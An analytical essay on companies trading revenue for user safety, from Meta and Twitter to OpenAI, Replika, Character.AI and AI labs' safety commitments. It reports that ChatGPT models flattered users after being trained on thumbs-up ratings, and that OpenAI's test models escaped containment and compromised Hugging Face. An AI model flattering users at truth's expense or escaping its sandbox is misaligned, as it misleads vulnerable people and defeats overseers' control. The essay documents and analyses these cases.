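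Investors' reaction to Meta's results that month suggests that they tolerate large costs while revenue is growing. Meta's quarterly profit was almost 50% below expectations, largely because of a $9.9 billion charge for its settlement with the states. A few hours before the results, a judge had ordered it to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a privacy case. The Straits Times reports that the shares nevertheless rose by as much as 7%. Revenue was higher than expected, and Meta had spent about $6 billion less than expected on data centres and other investments, so the rise doesn't show what investors think of the limits on teenagers.

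### Twitter under a new owner

Twitter had only one class of shares, so a bidder who offered enough could take control of the company and all its policies. Elon Musk did so on 27 October 2022, for $44 billion. He told advertisers that he had bought it "to try to help humanity" by giving people a place to debate a wide range of beliefs, and that he had not done it to make more money.

Many of the company's protections for users ended within seven weeks.

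| Date | What ended |
| --- | --- |
| 4 November 2022 | About half of the roughly 7,500 jobs at Twitter, including the team that studied harm caused by its algorithms |
| 23 November 2022 | Enforcement of the policy against misleading claims about COVID-19 |
| 12 December 2022 | The Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers that Twitter had set up in 2016 |

The first round of layoffs spared most of the staff who protected users. Yoel Roth, then head of trust and safety, said his department had lost about 15% of its people. The cuts went further after he left that month. Twitter, by then renamed X, later told Australia's online safety regulator that it had reduced its trust and safety staff by 30% by the end of May 2023. The number of engineers working on trust and safety had fallen from 279 to 55. Staff cuts like these take longer to reverse than a policy change, because rebuilding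 a team takes months.

Musk kept and expanded Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts. Twitter had begun testing it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. He also said the company should maximise "unregretted user-minutes". In principle this is a better goal than time spent, because it separates use that people endorse afterwards from use they don't, much as Kleinberg and colleagues do in their model. But outsiders cannot tell how much the goal affected decisions.

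The effect on use is uncertain because Twitter stopped publishing quarterly results when it became a private company. Its last count, for the second quarter of 2022, was 237.8 million daily users who could see ads. In 2024 X reported about 250 million. But Sensor Tower, a research firm that estimates mobile app use, estimated that daily users in the United States fell by 23% between November 2022 and February 2024. Neither figure is conclusive, because X had an interest in reporting a high number and Sensor Tower could not count people who used the website.

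Advertising revenue fell much more clearly. In July 2023 Musk said it had dropped by about 50%. Before the sale, advertising had made up about 90% of Twitter's income. Advertisers were reacting partly to there being fewer protections, but also to Musk's own posts and to a wave of impersonation after Twitter began selling verification badges. Even so, the drop fits Wieser's view that advertisers value a cleaner service, and Cristos Goodrow said much the same about YouTube.

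Musk accepted a large loss of revenue, as Zuckerberg had been prepared to do in 2018, but Musk did it to loosen protections. Both could do this because no outside shareholder could stop them. An owner with control can put principle ahead of revenue, but users benefit only if it is a principle they would have chosen themselves.

### What staff are paid to do

Employees choose which proposals to develop and test long before an owner makes a decision. Facebook changed its employee bonus formula on 5 February 2019. *Facebook's Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on 'Social' Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019) lists user growth, more sharing and better products among the six factors in the old formula, and the Irish Times (2019) adds revenue and savings. Facebook replaced these factors with four priorities. The first was progress on "the major social issues facing the internet and our company", and the others were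 building useful new products, supporting businesses and communicating better.

Facebook's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2020) shows how the new priorities entered the calculation for executives:

bonus = salary × target percentage × individual score × company score.

The social priority affected only the company score and had no fixed weight or target. A committee of directors set the score at its discretion and chose 110% for both halves of 2019. The Federal Trade Commission had announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for privacy violations that July, and the committee had listed privacy among the social issues for the second half.

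The sums were also small compared with executives' other pay. Sandberg received $902,740 in bonuses for 2019, about $82,000 more than she would have if the company score had been 100%. In March 2019 she also received shares worth about $20 million. A 1% rise in Facebook's share price would have added about $200,000 to their value, more than twice what the extra 10 points added to her bonus.

For ordinary employees the company score could matter more. The Verge Today's *Facebook employee bonus incentives social progress* gives the example of an employee earning $150,000, whose bonus would rise from $22,500 to $28,125 if the company had a good period. But nearly 36,000 employees shared the same company score, so one person's work on safety could hardly change it. Individual scores could vary much more, and for executives in 2019 they ranged from 0% to 300%.

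An engineer on a team with a target for sessions may have time for only one of two projects. The first would raise sessions by 0.2%, which helps the team meet its target and may lift the engineer's individual score from 100% to 125%. The second would reduce unwanted messages but lower sessions by 0.2%. It might improve the company score very slightly, if the directors noticed it. The engineer will probably choose the first project, even if senior managers would have approved the second. Because no manager refused the protective change, the record would not show that it was passed over.

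Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told Lev-Ram that there was no easy formula for measuring progress on the new goals and that the company would be "figuring this out" for the first time. Facebook had already increased the number of people working on safety and security from 10,000 to more than 30,000 in about two years, which was a more tangible change than the new bonus rules.

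Facebook kept social issues, including safety, at the top of its bonus priorities for the first half of 2020. But that April Zuckerberg declined to extend the reshare change to all posts, and Instagram twice refused during the year to make teenagers' accounts private by default. The bonus rules may have helped smaller protections win approval, but they did not change the outcome when a proposal threatened growth.

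Meta kept the social priority for 2025 but weakened its wording to "make progress on societal issues related to our business", again without a weight or a target (Meta, 2026). The directors set the company score at 115%, citing revenue growth of 22%, "continued growth and engagement", new wearable devices and the rebuilding of Meta's AI programme. They did not mention progress on societal issues. Meta had also raised executives' target bonus from 75% to 200% of salary and stopped using individual scores for them, so their pay now depends far more on the company score.

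Some shareholders have asked Meta to tie executives' pay more firmly to improvements in child safety. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) supported a proposal that Meta study whether this could be done. Shareholder proposals received little support at the meeting on 27 May 2026, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026). Zuckerberg held 61% of the votes, so he could have defeated the pay proposal even if every other shareholder had backed it.

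The bonus rules have mostly changed what Facebook announces. Investors' reactions in 2018 did not end either company's policy, and Facebook's shares recovered once executives explained the effect on revenue. Control of the company has had the most lasting effects, because whoever holds it can decide which losses to accept and which teams to keep. At Twitter, a new owner took less than two months to undo protections that the company had built over years.

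## Chatbots that were made less engaging

Facebook's score for meaningful interactions determined which posts people saw first. A chatbot company chooses a similar score when it trains a model, but that score shapes what the chatbot writes. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Over the following year OpenAI made ChatGPT less warm and then warmer again, while Google's rival chatbot, Gemini, gained users.

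### How ratings lead to flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its chatbot. The company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by other models. The model then writes its own responses to prompts, and the company uses reward signals to score them for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

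For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that people click under ChatGPT's answers. In simplified form, the reward for an answer is

reward = (1 − *w*)*q* + *wu*,

where *q* is the rating from the main signal, *u* is the rating users would give, and *w* is the weight on users' ratings. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer has a *q* of 0.8 and a *u* of 0.5, while a flattering one has a *q* of 0.6 and a *u* of 0.9.

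| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change in weight can reverse which answer the training favours. The switch happens at a weight of one third. OpenAI similarly believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

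The risk was already known. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a 2023 study in which Anthropic, a rival AI company, found that assistants trained on human feedback tended to give answers that matched users' beliefs. This tendency can arise even when training doesn't reward return visits. At OpenAI, return visits mattered later, when the company chose which version to release.

### The update of April 2025

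OpenAI's engineers built many versions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and tested a handful on users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The size of the increase is not public.

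The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. According to three employees, the team set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says some testers thought the model felt "slightly" off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the employees are right, the launch looks more like a decision to trust the numbers than an oversight.

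The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers, and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to please the people who rate it will tend to score well when more people rate it.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, 25 April. Users complained almost immediately that it called them geniuses and praised absurd ideas. On Sunday night the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Training may not have been the only cause, since Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who blamed unintended effects of the original instructions.

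The withdrawal comes close to a sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a version that people had returned to more often in the company's own test. But the most vocal users hated HH, and keeping it might have driven people away once the novelty wore off. OpenAI also went back only as far as an update from late March, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them.

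Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said in early August that it was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its weekly users had quadrupled in a year, so it was growing fast before the flattering updates, and the figures do not show how much the updates added.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

By the summer, OpenAI had evidence that very heavy use was associated with harm. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed another 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that use caused the harm, because lonely or unwell people may use a chatbot more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with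 ChatGPT, three of whom died.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. It also began to suggest breaks during long sessions. But OpenAI said it still paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, which is also a measure of engagement. The return rate rises when a person finishes a task quickly and comes back with the next one, but also when a person has come to depend on the chatbot for company.

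Three days later OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Many users protested. One Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, described GPT-4o as a source of warmth during anxiety and depression. Within days Altman announced that paying users could have the old model back. Free users, who had no subscription to cancel, did not get the choice. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked GPT-4o's return to the many complaints in Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit. Soon after the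 announcement, OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the menu by default for all paying users, according to VentureBeat.

The change to a cooler model fails the first test for a sacrifice, because OpenAI does not seem to have expected the loss. Altman wrote that the company had "for sure underestimated" how attached people were to certain qualities of GPT-4o (post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). He later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). OpenAI had also presented GPT-5 as more capable and presumably hoped that people would use it more.

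OpenAI did keep the safer model as its default. After the launch, it estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

### Code Orange

In October Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four people with access to the company's internal messages, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

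This target is compatible with OpenAI's promise in August not to judge success by time spent. But it still rewards whatever brings people back the next day, and HH had done well at that in April.

Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) goes further and argues that engagement fell because OpenAI made its model less sycophantic. The article doesn't measure the effect, and it discloses that the writer's partner works at Anthropic. The claim is plausible, since users in the April test had returned more often to the more flattering version, and Turley apparently believed something similar. But what Turley wrote is evidence of how OpenAI's management explained the problem, not of how much the safer behaviour reduced use.

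Other explanations fit the same period. Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Several employees told The Information that greater intelligence in the model no longer seemed to matter to most ChatGPT users, whereas earlier upgrades had sharply increased usage. GPT-5 also changed both the model's abilities and its tone, so comparing usage before and after the launch cannot separate their effects. OpenAI could do so by A/B testing models that differ only in tone, but neither Platformer nor the New York Times reports such a result.

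How much ChatGPT's growth slowed depends on the metric. Platformer wrote that use of ChatGPT had plateaued since the summer, but OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users at the end of February 2026. ChatGPT added about 50 million weekly users a month from late March to early August 2025 and about 30 million a month from then until February, so its weekly audience was still growing. Daily use or time spent may have stopped rising, and a 5% goal for daily users would make sense if they had.

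### Warmer models and code red

On 12 November, 14 weeks after GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it called "warmer by default" (*GPT‑5.1*, 2025). It also added preset styles, such as "candid" and "quirky". In one example from the announcement, a user who has spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 reassures the user briefly and then recommends a stain remover and a spare shirt. GPT-5.1's reply is almost entirely reassurance, including the thought that small mishaps make people more likeable.

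Reassurance is harmless in that situation, and a warm chatbot can still disagree with its user, so GPT-5.1 was not simply a return to GPT-4o. But OpenAI had cited users' wish for a chatbot that was enjoyable to talk to, and it released the model a few weeks after Turley set the growth goal. User demand and pressure to grow both favoured a warmer tone.

On 1 December, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a "code red". He told staff in a memo that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that other projects, including advertising, would have to wait (Fortune (2025)). He asked for improvements in the chatbot's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) added that work on AI agents would also slow down. Competition thus briefly delayed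 the introduction of ads, which give a company a direct reason to want more use. Altman postponed them because he needed the staff elsewhere.

OpenAI continued its safety work despite the pressure. Platformer reported that OpenAI said its next model, GPT-5.2, responded better to prompts about suicide and self-harm. The company's *Model Release Notes* show that it also kept adjusting the chatbot's tone.

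| Date | Change to ChatGPT's everyday model |
| --- | --- |
| 3 October 2025 | Better at recognising distress and calming conversations |
| 12 November 2025 | Warmer and more conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | More conversational and quicker to adapt its tone |
| 10 February 2026 | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | Fewer caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March 2026 | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |

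The change of 16 March, which removed teasers from the ends of answers, is the most relevant of these to users' welfare. A teaser prompts users to send another message, much as a notification prompts them to visit again, so removing teasers probably shortens some conversations. OpenAI gave no estimate of any lost use, and people who found the teasers irritating may have used ChatGPT more without them.

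OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and subscriber cancellations remained a problem, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). These figures do not show whether OpenAI met its goal of increasing daily users by 5%. Google announced in February 2026 that Gemini had passed 750 million monthly users (Fortune, 2026). By mid-2026, ChatGPT had close to one billion weekly users, according to The Information's *OpenAI*.

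### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal when he restored the model. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. Developers could still use the model in their own products.

OpenAI said that newer models offered the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates the model's popularity among subscribers, the only users who could choose it. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Still, such low usage suggests that the August protests had come from a small minority, and that removing the model would cost OpenAI little.

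The retirement doesn't count as a sacrifice, because OpenAI expected to lose few users and did not give users' welfare as its reason. It may have had reasons it did not state. Families had sued the company over deaths and mental health crises, and a California court was bringing a number of the cases together that winter, but OpenAI did not connect the lawsuits to the decision in its announcement.

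### Replika and erotic role-play

OpenAI dealt with users' emotional attachment to chatbots before ChatGPT existed. One of its customers in 2020 was Replika, an app in which people create a chatbot friend. Many users fell in love with their companions, and Replika began to charge for erotic messages. Some OpenAI employees considered this too risky for vulnerable people, while others thought adults should be free to choose. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, later told the New York Times that some of the harm to chatbot users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

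Replika kept operating, using other models. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, the company blocked erotic role-play for everyone and described its new filters as a safety measure. Users said their companions had become cold or lost their personalities, and some were so distressed that moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention services.

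About seven weeks later, in late March, Replika let only people who had joined before 1 February switch back to the old version. This protected the company's income from existing subscribers, but was also a defensible response to harm the removal had caused. Replika published no figure for the users or revenue it lost, and the original change is hard to treat as a free choice because of the Italian order. In 2025 the Italian authority fined Replika's maker €5 million over its handling of personal data and its lack of effective age checks.

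OpenAI began to move in the other direction in October 2025, when Altman announced that adult users of ChatGPT would be able to have erotic conversations. In January 2026 it was still working on a version for over-18s. OpenAI had given up a small customer over such conversations in 2021, when no rival chatbot was competing for its users.

### Character.AI's ban for minors

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, and teenagers were among its most devoted users. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It limited them to two hours of chat a day until then, and later offered them interactive stories instead. Unlike a time limit or a warning, the ban removed the product's main feature for all users under 18.

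Karandeep Anand, the company's chief executive, said that many teenagers would be disappointed and that he expected some to leave. He also said that minors made up less than 10% of the app's users, so the app could lose at most roughly a tenth of its users, though it could lose a larger share of the time spent on it if teenagers chatted for longer than adults. Total use since the ban is a poor guide to how many teenagers left, because most users are adults and a teenager who registered as an adult before the ban may still be counted as one.

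Character.AI was also under heavy pressure. Parents had sued it over their children's suicides, the Federal Trade Commission had asked it for information about its effects on minors, and two US senators had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before it announced its own ban. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the families' cases. No law yet required such a broad ban, so it is best described, like Instagram's Teen Accounts, as a sacrifice under pressure. Teenagers who wanted companionship from a chatbot could still turn to other apps, which the ban did not cover.

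### How far subscriptions help

OpenAI argued in August 2025 that its interests matched its users', because people who found ChatGPT helpful would subscribe "for the long haul". This argument has some force. A subscriber pays the same fee however long the conversations are, while every answer costs the company computing power. If a subscriber pays *p* a month, costs *c* a month to serve and cancels with probability *d* each month, the company can expect to earn

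(*p* − *c*)/*d*

from that person in total. The table uses ChatGPT's standard price of $20 a month and invented values for the rest.

| | Monthly cost | Chance of cancelling | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $2 | 10% | $180 |
| Longer chats | $4 | 10% | $160 |
| Longer chats and stronger attachment | $4 | 8% | $200 |

A company that earns its money from subscriptions loses money if conversations only get longer, but it gains if they make people less likely to cancel. Paying each month is also a more considered decision than opening an app, so it should reflect people's judgement somewhat better than time spent does. Payment is a less reliable guide to that judgement when the customer has become attached. The subscribers who demanded GPT-4o in August 2025 had more influence over OpenAI than free users did, and they used it to get back the model that flattered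 them. Replika went further and sold intimacy as a paid feature.

Most people use ChatGPT without paying, so OpenAI earns revenue from them only if it shows them ads or persuades them to upgrade. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that ads were coming to ChatGPT. It promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it would not optimise for time spent. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) doubted that this would last, because a company that makes money from ads will struggle to resist wanting more of them.

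On 26 March, OpenAI reported that its US ad pilot had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It planned to expand the pilot to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These results covered only the pilot's first weeks, and the effects of ads can take much longer to appear, as Pandora found.

### Anthropic's promise not to show ads

Anthropic took the opposite position in early 2026 and promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. The company argued in *Claude is a space to think* that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to maximise how long people spent with Claude and how often they returned. It added that the most useful conversation might be a short one. The pledge has no end date, but Anthropic said it would be open about its reasons if it needed to revisit the decision.

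Anthropic gave up possible revenue rather than use, since a chatbot without ads may well attract people. It advertised the difference during the Super Bowl. Altman called the campaign "dishonest" and described Claude as an expensive product for "rich people", according to AIChief. He added that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people in the United States used Claude. His point about access is fair, though he had an obvious interest in making it. Ads can pay for access for people who would not or could not subscribe, and Anthropic acknowledged that its choice had drawbacks.

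Altman's comparison also shows why the promise cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI. If ads earned OpenAI one cent a day for each of 900 million weekly users, they would bring in about $3.3 billion a year. Anthropic has far fewer consumers to show ads to and earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions. WhatsApp was in a similar position, since it could limit forwarding without losing advertising space.

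Anthropic has grown without ads. By August 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to TIME figures cited in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Much of that growth came from tools for software developers, so it is weak evidence that a consumer chatbot can do without ads.

Selling to businesses changes a provider's incentives more than selling subscriptions to individuals does. An employer wants finished work and has little reason to pay for flattery or companionship. If the employer pays by the amount of text a model processes, the provider still earns more from heavier use, but the employer can check whether the work was worth the bill. CTech (2026) reported that OpenAI, too, planned to concentrate on coding tools and business customers at the expense of the consumer market. By August, OpenAI was winding down Sora, a video app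 with an endless feed like TikTok's, to catch up with Anthropic.

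## What the cases suggest for safety decisions at AI labs

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models they could have sold, because they feared the damage the models might do. Platforms' records on time limits and like counts are some guide to how long such restraint lasts. But the people at risk are often different, since a teenager who loses sleep to Instagram is one of its users, while a hospital shut down by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have been any lab's customer.

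### What carries over

A lab, like a platform, learns what it gives up for a protection long before it learns the benefit. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its models in August 2026, which added about 20% in computing overhead. If all of a lab's work carried that overhead, the same computers could do about 83% as much of it (1/1.2). Nobody can say how many incidents the monitoring will prevent.

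The benefit of delaying a model's release can be hard to see even afterwards, because if the delay prevents an attack, there may be no evidence that it did. A lab also looks foolish if the model it delayed turns out to be harmless. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only a weaker version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that the larger versions would be used to spread misinformation. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, the concern "ended up being overblown".

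Rivals may also decline to follow. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work on new models. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Where the comparison breaks down

A platform that treats its users better may win back some of the lost time, as Facebook did when it sent fewer notifications, but a lab that prevents an attack on strangers gets no extra visits from them. In the two-firm model, harm to outsiders enters a firm's benefit *B* only through lawsuits, regulation, reputation or its managers' conscience. Suppose a safeguard prevents 50 of expected damage, of which the lab would have borne 8, and costs the lab 10 in lost use. The lab refuses it even if every rival adopts it, because 10 is more than 8. A matching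 condition removes the loss to rivals, but it doesn't give the lab a reason to count the 42 of damage that would fall on others.

Product tests are also nearly useless for assessing the risk of rare disasters. If a test on *n* people produces no serious incidents, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). A test on 10 million people with no incidents is therefore consistent with about 300 incidents among a billion users. This estimate also assumes that the few dangerous users were as likely as anyone else to be in the test.

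OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. A lab can switch off a dangerous model just as quickly if the model runs on the lab's own computers, but the lab cannot undo an attack or recall a stolen copy. Launching such a model first and measuring the harm later with a holdout group therefore makes little sense.

Refusing to launch an AI model does not remove the danger either because, unlike an unreleased Facebook feature, a model can do harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

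Labs have two advantages over platforms. Many of their customers are businesses, which are harder to hook than consumers. And only a few companies make the strongest models, so each can watch the others more easily.

Having few rivals helps less if breaking ranks brings a lasting lead. In the two-firm model, cooperation needed a patience *δ* of only 0.47, because a firm that dropped the measure earned 15 once and nothing afterwards. Suppose instead that the lead earns 5 in every later quarter. Keeping the measure is then better only if

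8/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 15 + 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which requires a *δ* of at least 0.7. If the lead earns 8 a quarter, no firm is patient enough.

A lead of this kind is plausible because models help build their successors. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model that staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. A lab can therefore keep benefiting from a model it doesn't release, which Instagram could not do with a feature it shelved.

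### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it "may adjust" its own requirements. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. OpenAI's requirements could weaken in response to a rival's lack of safeguards, whereas Meta's obligations under its August 2026 settlement grow stricter if its rivals accept equivalent rules.

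The full text, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is more restrictive than the summary. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and if it publicly acknowledges the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

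There is a sensible argument for this. If criminals can already get help from an unprotected model, blocking the same request on ChatGPT prevents much less harm. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's is also meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But if the rival is a new company with almost no safeguards, that requirement demands almost nothing of OpenAI. OpenAI would then rely entirely on its own judgement that overall risk had not risen. The framework provides for outside opinions, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

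The public-notice requirement is the clause's best feature because it lets outsiders know if OpenAI invokes the clause. Another passage requires OpenAI's safety advisers to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore influence OpenAI's standards without any formal adjustment, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

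### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

From September 2023 Anthropic had a firmer rule. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. This promise did not depend on what anyone else did, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that it covered both development and deployment.

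Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Its main reason is the problem from the two-firm model. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

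Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying post. Tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the company had a weak case for asking others to act. The US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. Some protections the old policy called for at higher levels might also be impossible for a company to achieve alone. For example, a RAND report described the strictest level of security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) as "currently not possible".

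An executive told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless.

The charge is partly right. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it did not skip a pause that was already due. But the point of promising in advance is to hold a company to a decision when following it becomes hard. Anthropic reported that the safeguards it had needed so far came "at reasonable costs", and it rewrote the policy before the more demanding part applied. Facebook similarly demoted harmful posts in 2020 only as far as it could without losing sessions.

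Version 3.0 still contains two promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Both promises depend on rivals. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

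Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The second is also less likely to apply as the number of close rivals grows. If Anthropic had four close rivals and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, there would be a 41% chance that all four met it. A fifth rival would reduce that to 33%. Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold, and admits that it will often have to use its "best judgment".

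Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This freedom has some value if the company's leaders are cautious, but it doesn't give rivals a reason to expect a pause or let outsiders demand one.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay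 $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Two months later, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Outsiders could at least count this benefit of the restriction, whereas a platform that hides like counts has no equivalent figure.

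The restriction on ordinary customers ended on 9 June, after nine weeks, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but passed risky questions about subjects such as hacking and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much" due to greater confidence in the company's safeguards.

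A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had yet built the safeguards such a release would need. The two statements can be reconciled because Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were deliberately imprecise, so they also diverted legitimate scientific and security work. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to release its best product.

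Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up. The $100 million in credits is a list price, and serving the model presumably cost less. Lost sales could have been larger than the credits. Anthropic's revenue reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August. Nine weeks at that rate would be about $11 billion, so each 1% that a public release of Mythos might have added was worth roughly $110 million. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic was smaller in April and may not have had enough computers to serve more customers.

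Rivals put little pressure on Anthropic to release Mythos more widely. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model and also planned to give it only to a small group of companies. The two labs made similar choices without any public agreement. Anthropic expected many others to have such models within 6 to 12 months of June, so it could wait for a while but not indefinitely.

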